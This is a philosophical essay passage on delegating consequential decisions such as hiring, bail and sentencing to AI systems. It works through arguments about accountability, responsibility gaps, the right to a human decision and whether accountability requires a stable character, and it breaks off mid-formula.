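# Delegating Consequential Decisions to AI Systems That Lack Stable Character or Moral Agency

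## The decisions being delegated and the argument against delegating them

Companies, hospitals, courts and armed forces use AI systems to make, or help people make, decisions such as who gets a job interview, which treatments an insurer pays for, whom a judge detains before trial and what a weapon fires at. A decision is *consequential* if it seriously affects someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood. Automation has gone furthest in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Matty Smith, 2026) reports a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use some sort of automated system to screen applicants. One objection to delegating consequential decisions to AI systems is that whoever makes them must be accountable to others, and an AI system cannot be held accountable.

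Suppose an employer advertises for an accountant and sixty people apply. A model scores each CV from 0 to 100 against the job description, the software ranks the CVs by score, and the top five go forward for interview. A recruiter with other things to do looks over the list for a minute and approves it. The applicant in ninth place, whose CV the recruiter never opened, gets a rejection that evening. (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested four models on a close relative of this task, with pools of 41 to 65 CVs and shortlists of five, though without a recruiter.)

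It is hard to say who rejected the ninth applicant. The recruiter pressed the button but formed no view about that applicant. The model produced the score. Someone at the employer chose to interview five people rather than ten, and someone else, perhaps at the vendor, wrote the scoring criteria. Any of these might have determined whether the applicant got an interview, but no person considered whether the applicant deserved one.

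Some writers question whether AI systems decide anything. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that deciding implies an intention of one's own, an inner picture of the situation and ultimately responsibility, so a machine whose purposes come from outside does not decide. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace what looks like a system's decision back to objectives, constraints and permissions that people chose. These writers may be right, but "decide" also has a less demanding sense, in which a system decides whenever its output settles what happens to someone. The ninth applicant's rejection is a decision in that sense, whatever one thinks about machine intentions. *Delegation* here means letting a system make a decision, or letting it produce a recommendation that in practice determines the decision.

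### Degrees of delegation

How much an organisation delegates is separate from how capable its software is. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a review of writing on the ethics of AI agents, draws on a distinction between technical and decisional autonomy. A system that scores ten thousand files overnight without help has a lot of technical autonomy, but if a person then reads the files and decides for themselves, the system has only advised.

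The smallest degree of delegation is asking an AI system for advice. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a CV sorter in use at a Dutch platform for academic vacancies. A committee member pastes in the job posting and uploads the applications, and the tool proposes an order in which to read them. It rejects nobody, but its order remains only advice if the committee reads every application. In a test on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant to the post, a reader who followed the tool's order would have reached 95% of the relevant candidates about halfway through. A committee that stopped there would have let the sorter reject everyone further down, including about seven relevant candidates.

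With a *human in the loop*, the system makes a recommendation and a person must approve it before it takes effect. The accountant's case works this way, as does a California health insurance rule in force since January 2025. Under that rule, insurers may use software when reviewing treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may refuse a request as medically unnecessary.

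A veto reverses the default. The system acts unless someone stops it, an arrangement that engineers call a human *on* the loop. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in its automatic mode, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while the crew can order it to hold fire. The difference from approval lies in what happens when the person does nothing. An inattentive approver holds everything up, at least in principle, whereas an inattentive crew lets everything through. (The recruiter shows why "in principle" matters, since she can approve without paying attention.)

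Finally, some decisions are made with no person involved. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* examined two recruitment platforms in January and February 2026, and one of them, Talenteria, offered knockout questions. These can remove an applicant who gives a disqualifying answer, for instance about a work permit, before any recruiter sees the file. The rule behind such a question may be a single line of code, so a decision can be fully delegated even to simple software.

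Real deployments often mix these arrangements. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed early studies and found that deployments often use a model's confidence to decide when to pass a case to a person or a stronger model. If an employer did this with job applications, the software would settle some cases alone and a recruiter would see the others. An applicant would probably not know which treatment they had received.

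### What the systems take in and put out

A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, based on data about others. It is calculated from a fixed list of facts, which for a defendant awaiting trial might be age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Its builders use records of many earlier defendants, whose later conduct they know, to fit a formula that gives each fact a weight. In the common logistic form, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a constant plus the weighted sum of the facts. If z is −0.85, p is about 0.30. If the formula fits well, about three in ten earlier defendants with that score failed to appear in court. The judge cannot tell from the score whether this defendant will appear, and someone still has to choose the threshold for detention.

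A *language model* takes in almost any kind of text and produces more text, so neither its inputs nor its answers are limited to a fixed list. It computes probabilities for the next fragment of text from everything that came before, the software picks a fragment, usually partly at random, and the process repeats. Given a CV, a job description and an instruction, it can write a score, a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons, and then draft the rejection letter. Because of the randomness, the same CV may get a different verdict on a second run. The model generates the reasons by the same process as the verdict, and although they read like an explanation, they may not describe what produced the verdict.

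A *decision model* writes nothing. As Tang and Zheng describe the design, the user supplies a state (a document or some structured data), a question and a list of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe, a company, released a commercial model of this type called Jev on 15 September 2026. The researchers behind *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gave it patient records together with a description of a clinical condition and the labels it could choose from. They got back a label, the probabilities and a confidence score, with no rationale. The confidence score is simple arithmetic on the probabilities. With K permitted answers and a highest probability p, it is

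c = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

so that three answers with a highest probability of 0.6 give c = 0.4. An even spread gives 0, and certainty gives 1. The score therefore adds no second opinion about the patient.

Decision models and language models differ less than their outputs suggest. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) describes how to turn an ordinary language model into a decision model by labelling the options A, B, C and so on, then reading off the probability the model gives each letter instead of having it generate text. Ul Haq and colleagues had both kinds of model score the same CVs on the same seven criteria, including required skills, experience and education. For each criterion, the decision models returned probabilities over several levels, while the language models picked one level. A shared formula turned both into a score out of 100, so a recruiter who saw only the score could not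 tell which kind of model had produced it.

### Three senses of responsibility

Asking who decided is partly asking who is responsible, and philosophers distinguish at least three senses of responsibility. These are easier to tell apart in a case without the model, where the recruiter reads the ninth CV herself, notices a two-year gap in employment and rejects the applicant because of it.

The rejection is *attributable* to her if it reflects her own character or values. Character here means lasting dispositions to notice, value and do certain things across different situations. If she thinks that people who leave work for two years lack commitment, and treats colleagues who take long leave as uncommitted too, the rejection reflects her character. If she had meant to invite the applicant and clicked on the wrong row, she would have caused the rejection, but it would not have reflected her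 values.

She is *answerable* for the rejection if others can ask her for her reasons. She can point to the gap, the applicant can reply that he spent those years caring for his father, and she can then defend her judgment or give it up. Even if her reason is bad, she is still answerable, because the rejection rested on a judgment that someone can challenge.

The recruiter is *accountable* for the rejection if others can fittingly blame her, sanction her or make her repair the harm. The applicant may resent what she did, her employer may reprimand her, and she may owe the applicant an apology and a second look at his file. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson separated accountability from attributability because demands and adverse treatment raise questions of fairness. Suppose the recruiter learned her trade in an office where everyone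 threw out such CVs, and she never had a real chance to learn better. The rejection would still reflect her values, but it might be unfair to punish her for it.

The three-way division comes from Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), which argued that T. M. Scanlon's theory of responsibility conflates attributability with answerability and neglects accountability. Angela Smith's 2012 reply, which has the same main title, instead defends a unified account. Attributionists hold that if an act is attributable to someone in the right way, others may hold that person accountable for it, with no extra condition about upbringing or control. This disagreement affects how much an AI system would need to qualify as responsible.

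Lawyers and students of public administration often mean something more institutional by accountability. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from Mark Bovens, for whom an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For example, the recruiter could be the actor and an employment tribunal the forum. This definition covers answerability and a good part of accountability, but it leaves out the word "fittingly", so it can be met even when a tribunal imposes consequences on someone who does not deserve them.

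### The argument in five premises

The argument also relies on the idea of a *moral agent*, a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

1. Only someone whom others can hold accountable should make certain decisions.
2. Others can hold a decider accountable only if it is a moral agent with a stable character.
3. Present AI systems are not moral agents and have no stable character.
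4. When such a system decides, no person bears the responsibility in its place.
5. A human approver does not repair this, because approvers defer to the system.

Conclusion: nobody should delegate these decisions to present AI systems, even with an approver.

Premises 1 to 3 rule out the system as the decider, but one could reply that a person or company can be responsible for the system. According to premise 4, nobody can, which leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. Premise 5 concerns the recruiter and rests on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

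The word "and" makes premise 3 stronger than the argument needs. Premise 2 sets two requirements, and failing either one disqualifies a system. Anyone who defends delegation by disputing premise 3 therefore has to show both that the system is a moral agent and that it has a stable character.

This argument is a reconstruction, since writers usually make it in parts and do not all draw the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues, working from published literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals, provide material for several premises: nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, responsibility spreads across many firms and teams, people defer to machines, and the person officially in charge may lack the authority to intervene. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, concentrates on moral agency. Dai thinks AI systems may be agents if an agent is anything that represents the world and acts to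 change it, but that they lack the control over most harms that responsibility requires. They do not qualify under the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of an agent as a being that asks what kind of person an action would make it, because they have no desire of their own to become anything. This second point comes closest to the part of premise 3 that concerns character.

One can accept or deny each premise separately. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) agrees with premise 3 that AI systems are not moral agents, but concludes that public offices should embed them in complete networks of human moral agency. That makes sense only if people can bear the responsibility, contrary to premise 4. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed also rejects premise 4, in effect, by comparing AI to a dog whose owner gets sued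 when it bites someone.

Others would reject an earlier premise. Someone who cares only about how often decisions turn out right has no reason to accept premise 1. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) challenges premise 2 by proposing that the law could make an AI system itself the target of sanctions, as long as sanctions are always possible. On premise 3, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp which holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle be a moral agent. Someone can hold that view and still think that no present system is complex enough.

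What a person should want in practice depends on which premise they reject. Someone who rejects only premise 5 has reason to insist on human approvers and to give them time to read the files. Someone who rejects premise 4 can do without the approver, as long as it is clear in advance which person or company will answer for the ninth applicant's rejection.

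## Why a decision might need someone accountable

People might accept premise 1, that certain decisions need an accountable decider, for several reasons: wrongdoers deserve blame, the prospect of blame makes people careful, giving reasons lets others correct mistakes, and the person affected deserves recognition from someone who understands what is at stake. The choice of reason matters because some require only that someone behind the system be accountable, while others apply to whoever actually makes the decision.

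### Blame, care and correction

Suppose again that the recruiter reads the ninth CV herself and rejects the applicant because she looks down on people who leave work to care for a parent. Many people would think she deserves his resentment, even if resenting her never gets him an interview. If they are right, accountability is worth having for its own sake. But this reason applies only to wrongdoing, and not every mistake is a wrong. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, already tolerates some mistaken convictions. An innocent person who goes to prison after a careful trial suffers a terrible harm, but perhaps nobody deserves blame for it.

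The prospect of blame may also make people careful. A recruiter who expects to be blamed for careless rejections has a reason to read the CVs, as long as the blame depends on what she did. If her manager blames her for every bad shortlist, whether or not she read the CVs, she gains nothing by reading them. Huq similarly argues that legal liability does not deter people if courts impose it based on statistics about others. Blame can also make people careful when someone or something else makes the decision. A software company that expects to pay for its model's errors has a reason to test the model.

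When someone gives reasons for a decision, the person affected has something to dispute. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one person looked into the result. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* describes MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely accused up to 40,000 people. Appealing had become harder because the state had laid off many of its case workers in the same process.

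A decision may need someone accountable for it even when it comes with written reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and evidence, which a human referee then signs or revises. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A claimant could dispute the reasons in such a ruling, but a referee who spent five minutes on it may have no reasons of her own to defend or give up.

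### Recognition respect

The remaining reason applies even when nothing goes wrong. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a claim to *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents.
2. Judges, doctors and others in similar roles have duties towards the particular people they make decisions about.
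3. When such a decision cuts deep into someone's life, as a life sentence does, respect requires somebody to *bear the moral weight* of it. They must endorse the decision for this particular person, with an awareness of what it means for that person's life.
4. An AI system can predict or recommend, but it cannot do this. It has no self-consciousness or emotions, and it does not share the person's vulnerability.
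5. Someone who merely reports the system's output does not do it either.
6. So a judge or doctor who delegates such a decision denies the person recognition respect, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

Of the four reasons, only this one clearly requires something of the decider. A company can pay compensation for a decision that nobody at the company made, but on Susienka's view it cannot later give the person affected the attention they should have received when the decision was made.

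Step 4 depends on what machines can be, which is a question for later. Step 3 is open to doubt because human deciders often fail to do what it requires. Huq argues that being judged by an official who sizes people up quickly and may simply dislike them can be more degrading than getting an answer from an impersonal machine. Susienka could reply that the hurried official also fails to show respect, and should have fewer cases. That seems right, but if a claimant can only choose between a hurried official and a machine, her argument no longer clearly supports choosing the official.

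Someone should look at the particulars of a case before deciding that a generalisation applies to it. Susienka goes further, adding that we can learn nothing about an individual case from statistics about other people. This is too strong. A doctor who advises against an operation because it rarely helps patients of that age is also generalising, and the patient would be foolish to ignore the advice.

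A related argument does not depend on what the decider feels or understands. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend "role-reversibility" in judgment, which *Strange Loops* (2019) summarises as a demand for equality between deciders and the people they affect. A judge might one day be a defendant under the same law, but a machine will not. A review in the online journal Jotwell treats robot judges as a challenge to human dignity for this kind of reason. This requirement is easier to satisfy than Susienka's, since even a bored judge meets it, but it is perhaps also less valuable.

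Susienka also worries that a society that hands work like sentencing to machines may stop asking whether its laws are just. A judge who has to impose a sentence keeps facing that question. Susienka accepts that delegation may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge. She leaves the question of which decisions need a human to public deliberation.

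### The right to a human decision

Some lawmakers have turned these concerns into rights. Huq traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automated profiling. The best-known version is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. Article 22 does not apply if a person meaningfully reviews the output.

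*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of that right: appealing to a human reviewer, opting out of a machine decision in advance, and keeping machines out of some decisions entirely. Canada's rules for federal institutions come close to the third, since a human must make the final decision whenever a system falls in one of the two highest impact levels, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports. The United Kingdom has loosened its rules and, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), now permits solely automated decisions unless they use specially protected kinds of data. People can still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

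Huq rejects all the main justifications for a right to have a human make the state's decisions about a person. He thinks machines are often more accurate than humans at tasks both can perform. On reasons, he observes that the state gives none for many of its decisions (the US Supreme Court does not explain why it declines a case), and that designers build their reasons into a system before it is applied to anyone. He also doubts that scattered individuals could use such a right to check the power of governments and large companies.

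Huq's most interesting argument is that letting everyone the machine refuses appeal to a person could add more errors than it removes. Some of those who appeal will be like Catherine Taylor, whom the machine was wrong to refuse, but others, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, will be people it was right to refuse. The reviewer cannot reliably tell them apart, and appeals will tend to come from people with money and education rather than those with the best cases. When an Elizabeth wins, a benefit goes to someone who does not qualify, or in a bail case a dangerous defendant goes free. Huq would rather improve the data and audit the system, so he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

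The main question is how anyone finds out that a system is badly calibrated. Audits catch the faults that auditors look for, and auditors can learn where to look from complaints. Huq grants that reviewing individual cases might help diagnose wider problems, which is a reason to keep some appeals. He also says that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. That could rule out many decisions, including how much risk justifies detaining a defendant.

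Other lawyers disagree about what should follow. Cary Coglianese sides with Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), and expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) agrees that the existing right has failed, but calls for other legal means for people to shape and contest automated decisions. Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) argues for an individual right to contest, modelled on due process. Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) argues that flaws in human judgment do not justify replacing it with machines, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The philosopher Mathias Risse would prohibit delegating meaningful human accountability in areas such as criminal justice and immigration.

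### Formulas against experts

The most serious objection to premise 1 is that outcomes matter more than accountability. If a machine makes fewer mistakes, insisting on an accountable human means more people suffer from wrong decisions, and they might reasonably ask what they gained from that accountability.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl presented evidence that formulas can predict outcomes better than experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), the classic meta-analysis on the question, pooled 136 studies in which experts and fixed formulas predicted the same outcomes, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, experts and formulas did about equally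 well.

Huq reports later work with a similar result. A 2005 meta-analysis found that statistical methods gave the most accurate predictions of which sex offenders would reoffend, and in two later studies probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. (Research on bail points the same way, though its critics dispute whether anyone can predict individual violence.)

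A system with better average accuracy can still make mistakes that an expert would catch at once. *Strange Loops* discusses a model of pneumonia risk that would have "courted medical disaster" if doctors had relied on it alone. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk, but they survived because hospitals treated them so intensively. These studies also score predictions against outcomes that researchers can later observe, such as a new arrest, whereas nobody can observe whether a criminal sentence was fair.

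Human deciders also disagree with each other. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which had bound judges, were only advisory. Crystal Yang, whose study Huq cites, found that differences between judges doubled after the ruling, so that a defendant who happened to be assigned a harsh judge could get six extra months. Whether every such difference is unjust depends on what punishment is for. But holding judges accountable for individual cases does little to expose the differences, because each judge may have good reasons for each sentence. The role of luck appears only when someone compares the judges.

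### 600 wrong decisions against 300

Suppose an accountable human gets 6% of decisions wrong and an unaccountable machine gets 3% wrong. Over 10,000 decisions, choosing the human would mean wrong decisions for 300 more people. Accountability would have to be valuable enough to justify those additional errors.

The deterrence argument adds nothing here. If fear of blame makes the human careful, that care is already part of why the error rate is 6% and not higher. This leaves blame and recognition (and appeals, which come in below). Let *h* be the harm that a wrong decision does to someone, *r* the value to each person of having an accountable human decide their case, and *b* the further value, to each person the human wrongs, of having someone to blame. Then the human is the better choice if

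10,000*r* + 600*b* > 300*h*

If only blame counts, *b* must be more than half of *h*. It is hard to believe that being able to blame someone makes up for more than half the harm of a mistaken year in prison. If only recognition counts, *r* must be more than just 3% of *h*, because all 10,000 people receive recognition, including the 9,400 whose cases the human gets right. If a wrong rejection would leave a job applicant unemployed for a year, 3% of that harm is about eleven days without work. Some applicants might accept that to have a person consider them, though probably not if the person is a recruiter who glances at a list.

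Higher stakes do not obviously strengthen the case for a human decision-maker. Recognition may matter more when a life depends on the decision, as Susienka thinks, but a mistake also does more harm. A patient who chose to have a doctor decide would be accepting an extra three-in-a-hundred chance of wrongly losing treatment. Someone could object that respect is a right and should not be weighed against other benefits. But the extra 300 people presumably have rights as well, and Susienka's exceptions suggest that she does not treat recognition as absolute.

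The answer can change if the machine's errors fall on one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people belong to a minority, the human's errors fall evenly, and the machine's errors all fall on the minority. Switching to the machine then raises the number of wronged minority members from 60 to 300 and lowers the number for everyone else from 540 to zero. There are fewer errors in total, but each minority member's chance of a wrong decision rises from 6% to 30%, and they have a strong complaint about being made worse off so that everyone else can be better off. Huq replies that human errors can also fall along group lines, and in larger numbers. Where that is true, going back to the human does not help. The complaint is also more about fairness than accountability, since a biased human who answers for every decision would face it too.

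Appeals matter more directly. If the figures count errors before any appeal, and appeals put right half of the human's errors but none of the machine's, each leaves 300 people wronged. Any higher success rate favours the human. Yet the advantage comes from the appeal, and not from who decided first. If people could appeal against the machine with the same success, it would leave only 150 wronged. (This ignores the Elizabeth Taylors, who would add errors on both sides.)

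### Automatic lifts

About a hundred years ago, lifts had operators who worked the doors and the lever. AI Futures notes that when automatic lifts replaced them, liability for accidents moved to the manufacturer for faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. Few people today would feel safer or more respected if their lift had an operator.

A lift can kill its passengers, but it makes no judgment about them, which explains the difference better than low stakes would. It takes everyone who presses the button for the fourth floor to the fourth floor, so nobody has to justify to one passenger why another got a different result. People also agree on what a lift should do, and they usually notice when it fails. The ninth applicant cannot tell whether his rejection was a mistake, and he might not agree with the employer about what would count as one.

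A lift that scanned its passengers and refused to carry anyone it classed as a likely thief would be no more likely to fall than an ordinary lift. But someone it refused would want to know why, and would want a person to answer. If that is right, premise 1 is most plausible when applied only to decisions that judge people, and much less plausible when applied to every automated process that could hurt them.

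## Why accountability might require a stable character

According to premise 2, others can hold a decider accountable only if it is a moral agent with a stable character. The need for a stable character is less obvious than the need for moral agency. If the recruiter rejects a man out of contempt for carers, she has wronged him, and it is unclear why it should matter whether she will feel the same contempt next month.

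People who think accountability requires a stable character may have either of two claims in mind. One is that a person can be blamed for a past act only if it came from something lasting in their character. The other is that character lets people predict what someone will do, and so decide whether to trust them. Only the first claim is directly about accountability, but the two are easy to confuse because a nasty trait seems to justify both blaming someone and keeping them out of a job.

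### Hume and Aristotle

David Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argues for the claim about blame roughly as follows:

1. An act is over as soon as someone has done it.
2. Blame and punishment fall on persons, who last.
3. So an act can count against a person only if it came from some cause in their character or disposition.
4. If it came from nothing "durable and constant" in them, it leaves nothing bad behind. The act may break every moral rule, but the person does not answer for it.

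Hume thinks an act makes a person blameworthy only as proof of bad principles in the mind, and he uses this to explain several ordinary practices. People do not blame someone for what they did in ignorance, because the cause ended with the act. They blame hasty acts less than deliberate ones, because a hasty temper operates only now and then. They also forgive a wrongdoer who repents and reforms, because once the person's principles have changed, the act is no longer proof of bad ones.

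In his wider discussion of free will, Hume was defending compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* counts his defence among the most influential. His argument works well against the view that responsible acts have no cause, since an act that came from nothing in a person would hardly be theirs. But a flash of spite is also a cause in the person, and it can be gone in a minute. Shortly after making the argument, Hume writes that moral feeling responds to acts as signs of "internal character, passions, and affections". If a brief passion is enough, blame does not need a lasting character.

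Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, sets a condition that sounds even stricter. To act virtuously, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". He is explaining how people can become just by doing just acts, when anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already. He answers that doing a just act differs from acting as a just person does. Similarly, someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because another person told them what to write, without being a grammarian.

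This is a condition for credit as a just person, and Aristotle does not extend it to blame. He does think that people deserve praise and blame for their virtues and vices, but he also attaches praise and blame to voluntary acts, and whether an act is voluntary depends on the moment of action. In *Book 5* of the same work he distinguishes four ways of harming someone:

- If nobody could reasonably have expected the harm, it is a misfortune.
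- If the person could have expected it but acted without vice, it is a mistake.
- If the person acted knowingly but without deliberating, for instance in anger, it is an act of injustice, though it does not show that they are an unjust person.
- If the person deliberately chose the harm, they are unjust.

So Aristotle thinks someone who lashes out in anger deserves blame even if they have no settled vice. That counts against using his remark about firm character to support premise 2.

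### Watson, Shoemaker and Smith

Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) also gives character a limited role, because it separates attributability from accountability. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005), Watson ties attributability to who someone is, but accountability to whether sanctions would be fair. Whether they are fair may depend on what the person understood and could control, neither of which requires a lasting trait.

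Even attributability may not need lasting traits. Watson describes it as appraising someone "as an adopter of ends" (quoted in The Fourth Heaven, a personal blog, 2008), and a person can adopt an end one day and drop it the next.

Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) distinguishes three senses of responsibility. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability assesses someone's character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for others. An agent can be responsible in one sense but not another. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him to be worthless. Shoemaker thinks her care reflects on who she is, but that it would be pointless to demand her reasons for it. If an attitude can reflect someone's character without their being answerable for it, perhaps an agent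 can also be answerable and accountable without having much character.

Angela Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* rejects this division. She suspects that the mother's care does have reasons behind it, since a woman who gave her son up at birth would presumably not feel it. For Smith, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgments about what matters. She does not treat traits as a separate thing to be responsible for. If a manager is responsible for her contempt for non-white people and for refusing to hire Black applicants, Smith thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the manager is also responsible for her racism.

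So Shoemaker and Smith disagree about how many kinds of responsibility there are, but neither makes accountability depend on a lasting character.

### A kind teacher's cruel act

A teacher has been patient with her pupils for twenty years. One morning, to get a laugh, she mimics a boy's stammer in front of the class. She is not ill or exhausted, nobody put her up to it, and she never does anything like it again.

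The boy has good reason to resent what she did, and she owes him an apology. It is therefore hard to believe that she is blameless, as she seems to be if blame needs a lasting cause. Hume's account of repentance adds to the problem, because she has no bad principle to reform and so would have nothing to repent of.

A defender of Hume could say that the teacher was cruel all along. Hume thinks that odd behaviour usually has a hidden explanation, as when an obliging man gives a peevish answer because he has toothache. But a toothache is not a character trait. And if the only evidence for the teacher's hidden cruelty is the one act it is supposed to explain, then any act could count as coming from character, and the requirement would no longer rule anything out.

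Her friends might say that the joke was quite unlike her, which may soften the blame and prompt someone to check whether she was unwell. But if she was well, acting out of character does not cancel the boy's complaint. In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible is largely a response to the goodwill, contempt or indifference they show towards others. The boy resents her contempt, even if it lasted no longer than the joke.

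The teacher's twenty years of good conduct matter more to the head teacher, who has to decide whether to leave her in charge of the class, than to the boy she mocked. They are good evidence that she will not do it again. If she had mocked a pupil every week, the boy's complaint about that morning would be much the same, but the head teacher should remove her.

### A judge with no memory

A judge decides who stays in jail before trial. The law tells her to detain anyone who has missed two court dates in the past year and to release everyone else. Each morning she wakes with a new temperament and no memory of earlier cases. She is stern on Monday, soft-hearted on Tuesday and bored on Wednesday, but she always reads the file and applies the rule correctly.

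Applying a rule correctly every time is arguably itself a settled trait. It would meet the thin definition of virtue that Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, takes from Aristotle and Aquinas, which requires little more than a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well. Tabaczek thinks an AI system might meet that definition, though he doubts that one could have properly human virtues. Without even this disposition, her record would be a very long run of luck. So the example has to include some stability, but it leaves out most of what people mean by character, since she need not care about justice or the defendants from one day to the next.

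Aristotle would presumably say that the judge gives just rulings without being just. But he also says that the products of an art have their goodness in themselves. A correct ruling is rather like that for the defendant, because if the law entitles him to go free, the ruling frees him whatever the judge's character.

A judge counts a postponed hearing as a missed one and jails a man she should have released. If his lawyer comes back the same afternoon, she can give her reason, see that it was mistaken, order his release and apologise, so she is plainly answerable for the decision.

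On Friday the judge remembers nothing of the ruling she made on Thursday. She can still be answerable for it on Smith's account, which requires only that people had reasons others can reasonably expect them to defend, not that they remember those reasons. She can read the ruling and then defend or withdraw it. She could not do this without a written record, so the record replaces part of her memory.

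Sanctions are more difficult. Hume's argument is stronger here than in the teacher's case, because by Friday neither the carelessness nor any memory of it remains, and reprimanding her may feel like scolding a stranger. Still, forgetting does not normally cancel a debt. If she had backed her car into a neighbour's fence on Thursday, she would still owe him for the damage on Friday.

Deterrence would also work better than one might expect. Some philosophers justify blame entirely by its effects on later conduct. Moritz Schlick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that asking who is responsible amounts to asking whose motives to influence. Last month's reprimand cannot influence this judge, but a card on her desk listing the penalties for careless rulings could do so every morning.

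The judge's lack of settled traits does real damage if the law leaves more to her judgment. If it tells her to detain anyone who poses a substantial risk of fleeing, she might jail a defendant on Monday whom she would have sent home on Tuesday. She could defend either ruling on the day she made it, but defendants could not know what to expect, and like cases would not get like treatment. These are good reasons not to appoint her, and they would apply even if she answered for every ruling.

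### Trusting people and trusting walls

The judge is accountable for rulings that nobody could have predicted. Hume's own examples show the reverse, that something can be predictable without being accountable. He is as sure that an honest, wealthy friend will not stab him for his silver inkstand as that his solidly built house will not fall down. He also observes that a prisoner planning an escape considers the jailer's stubbornness as well as the walls and bars.

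Hume is surely right that people rely on one another in this way all the time. But being dependable is not enough to make something accountable, since nobody holds a dependable wall accountable. The claim about trust is therefore a poor argument for premise 2. It supports a different requirement, that people should know roughly how a decision-maker will behave before they let it decide. A machine could meet this requirement without being a moral agent.

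### Do people have stable characters?

If accountability requires a stable character, many people might not be accountable either. Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 article, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued from psychological experiments that people mostly lack broad traits such as honesty or compassion, and that small features of a situation often explain behaviour better. This view is called situationism.

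In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a theological seminary to give a talk in another building, past a man who sat slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, 26 of 40 participants followed orders to the end and gave a stranger what they believed were 450-volt shocks. It is unlikely that so many of them were unusually cruel.

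Defenders of Aristotle can reply that he considered virtue rare and complained that most people prefer talking about it to practising it. This may defend his account of virtue, but it doesn't support premise 2, because if accountability requires a firm character and few people have one, then few people are accountable.

Another reply, developed by Rachana Kamtekar and others, is that the experiments test for the wrong thing. A compassionate person does not help at every opportunity, because other considerations also count. Darley and Batson suggested that some of the hurried students were torn between helping the man in the doorway and helping the experimenter who was relying on them. That seems fair to the students, but it is harder to see what consideration could have justified Milgram's participants in going up to 450 volts.

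The most useful reply is statistical. Psychologists have long known that honesty in one situation predicts honesty in another only weakly, with correlations of perhaps 0.2. In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that researchers should average over many occasions before concluding that people are inconsistent. If any two acts correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of n acts correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

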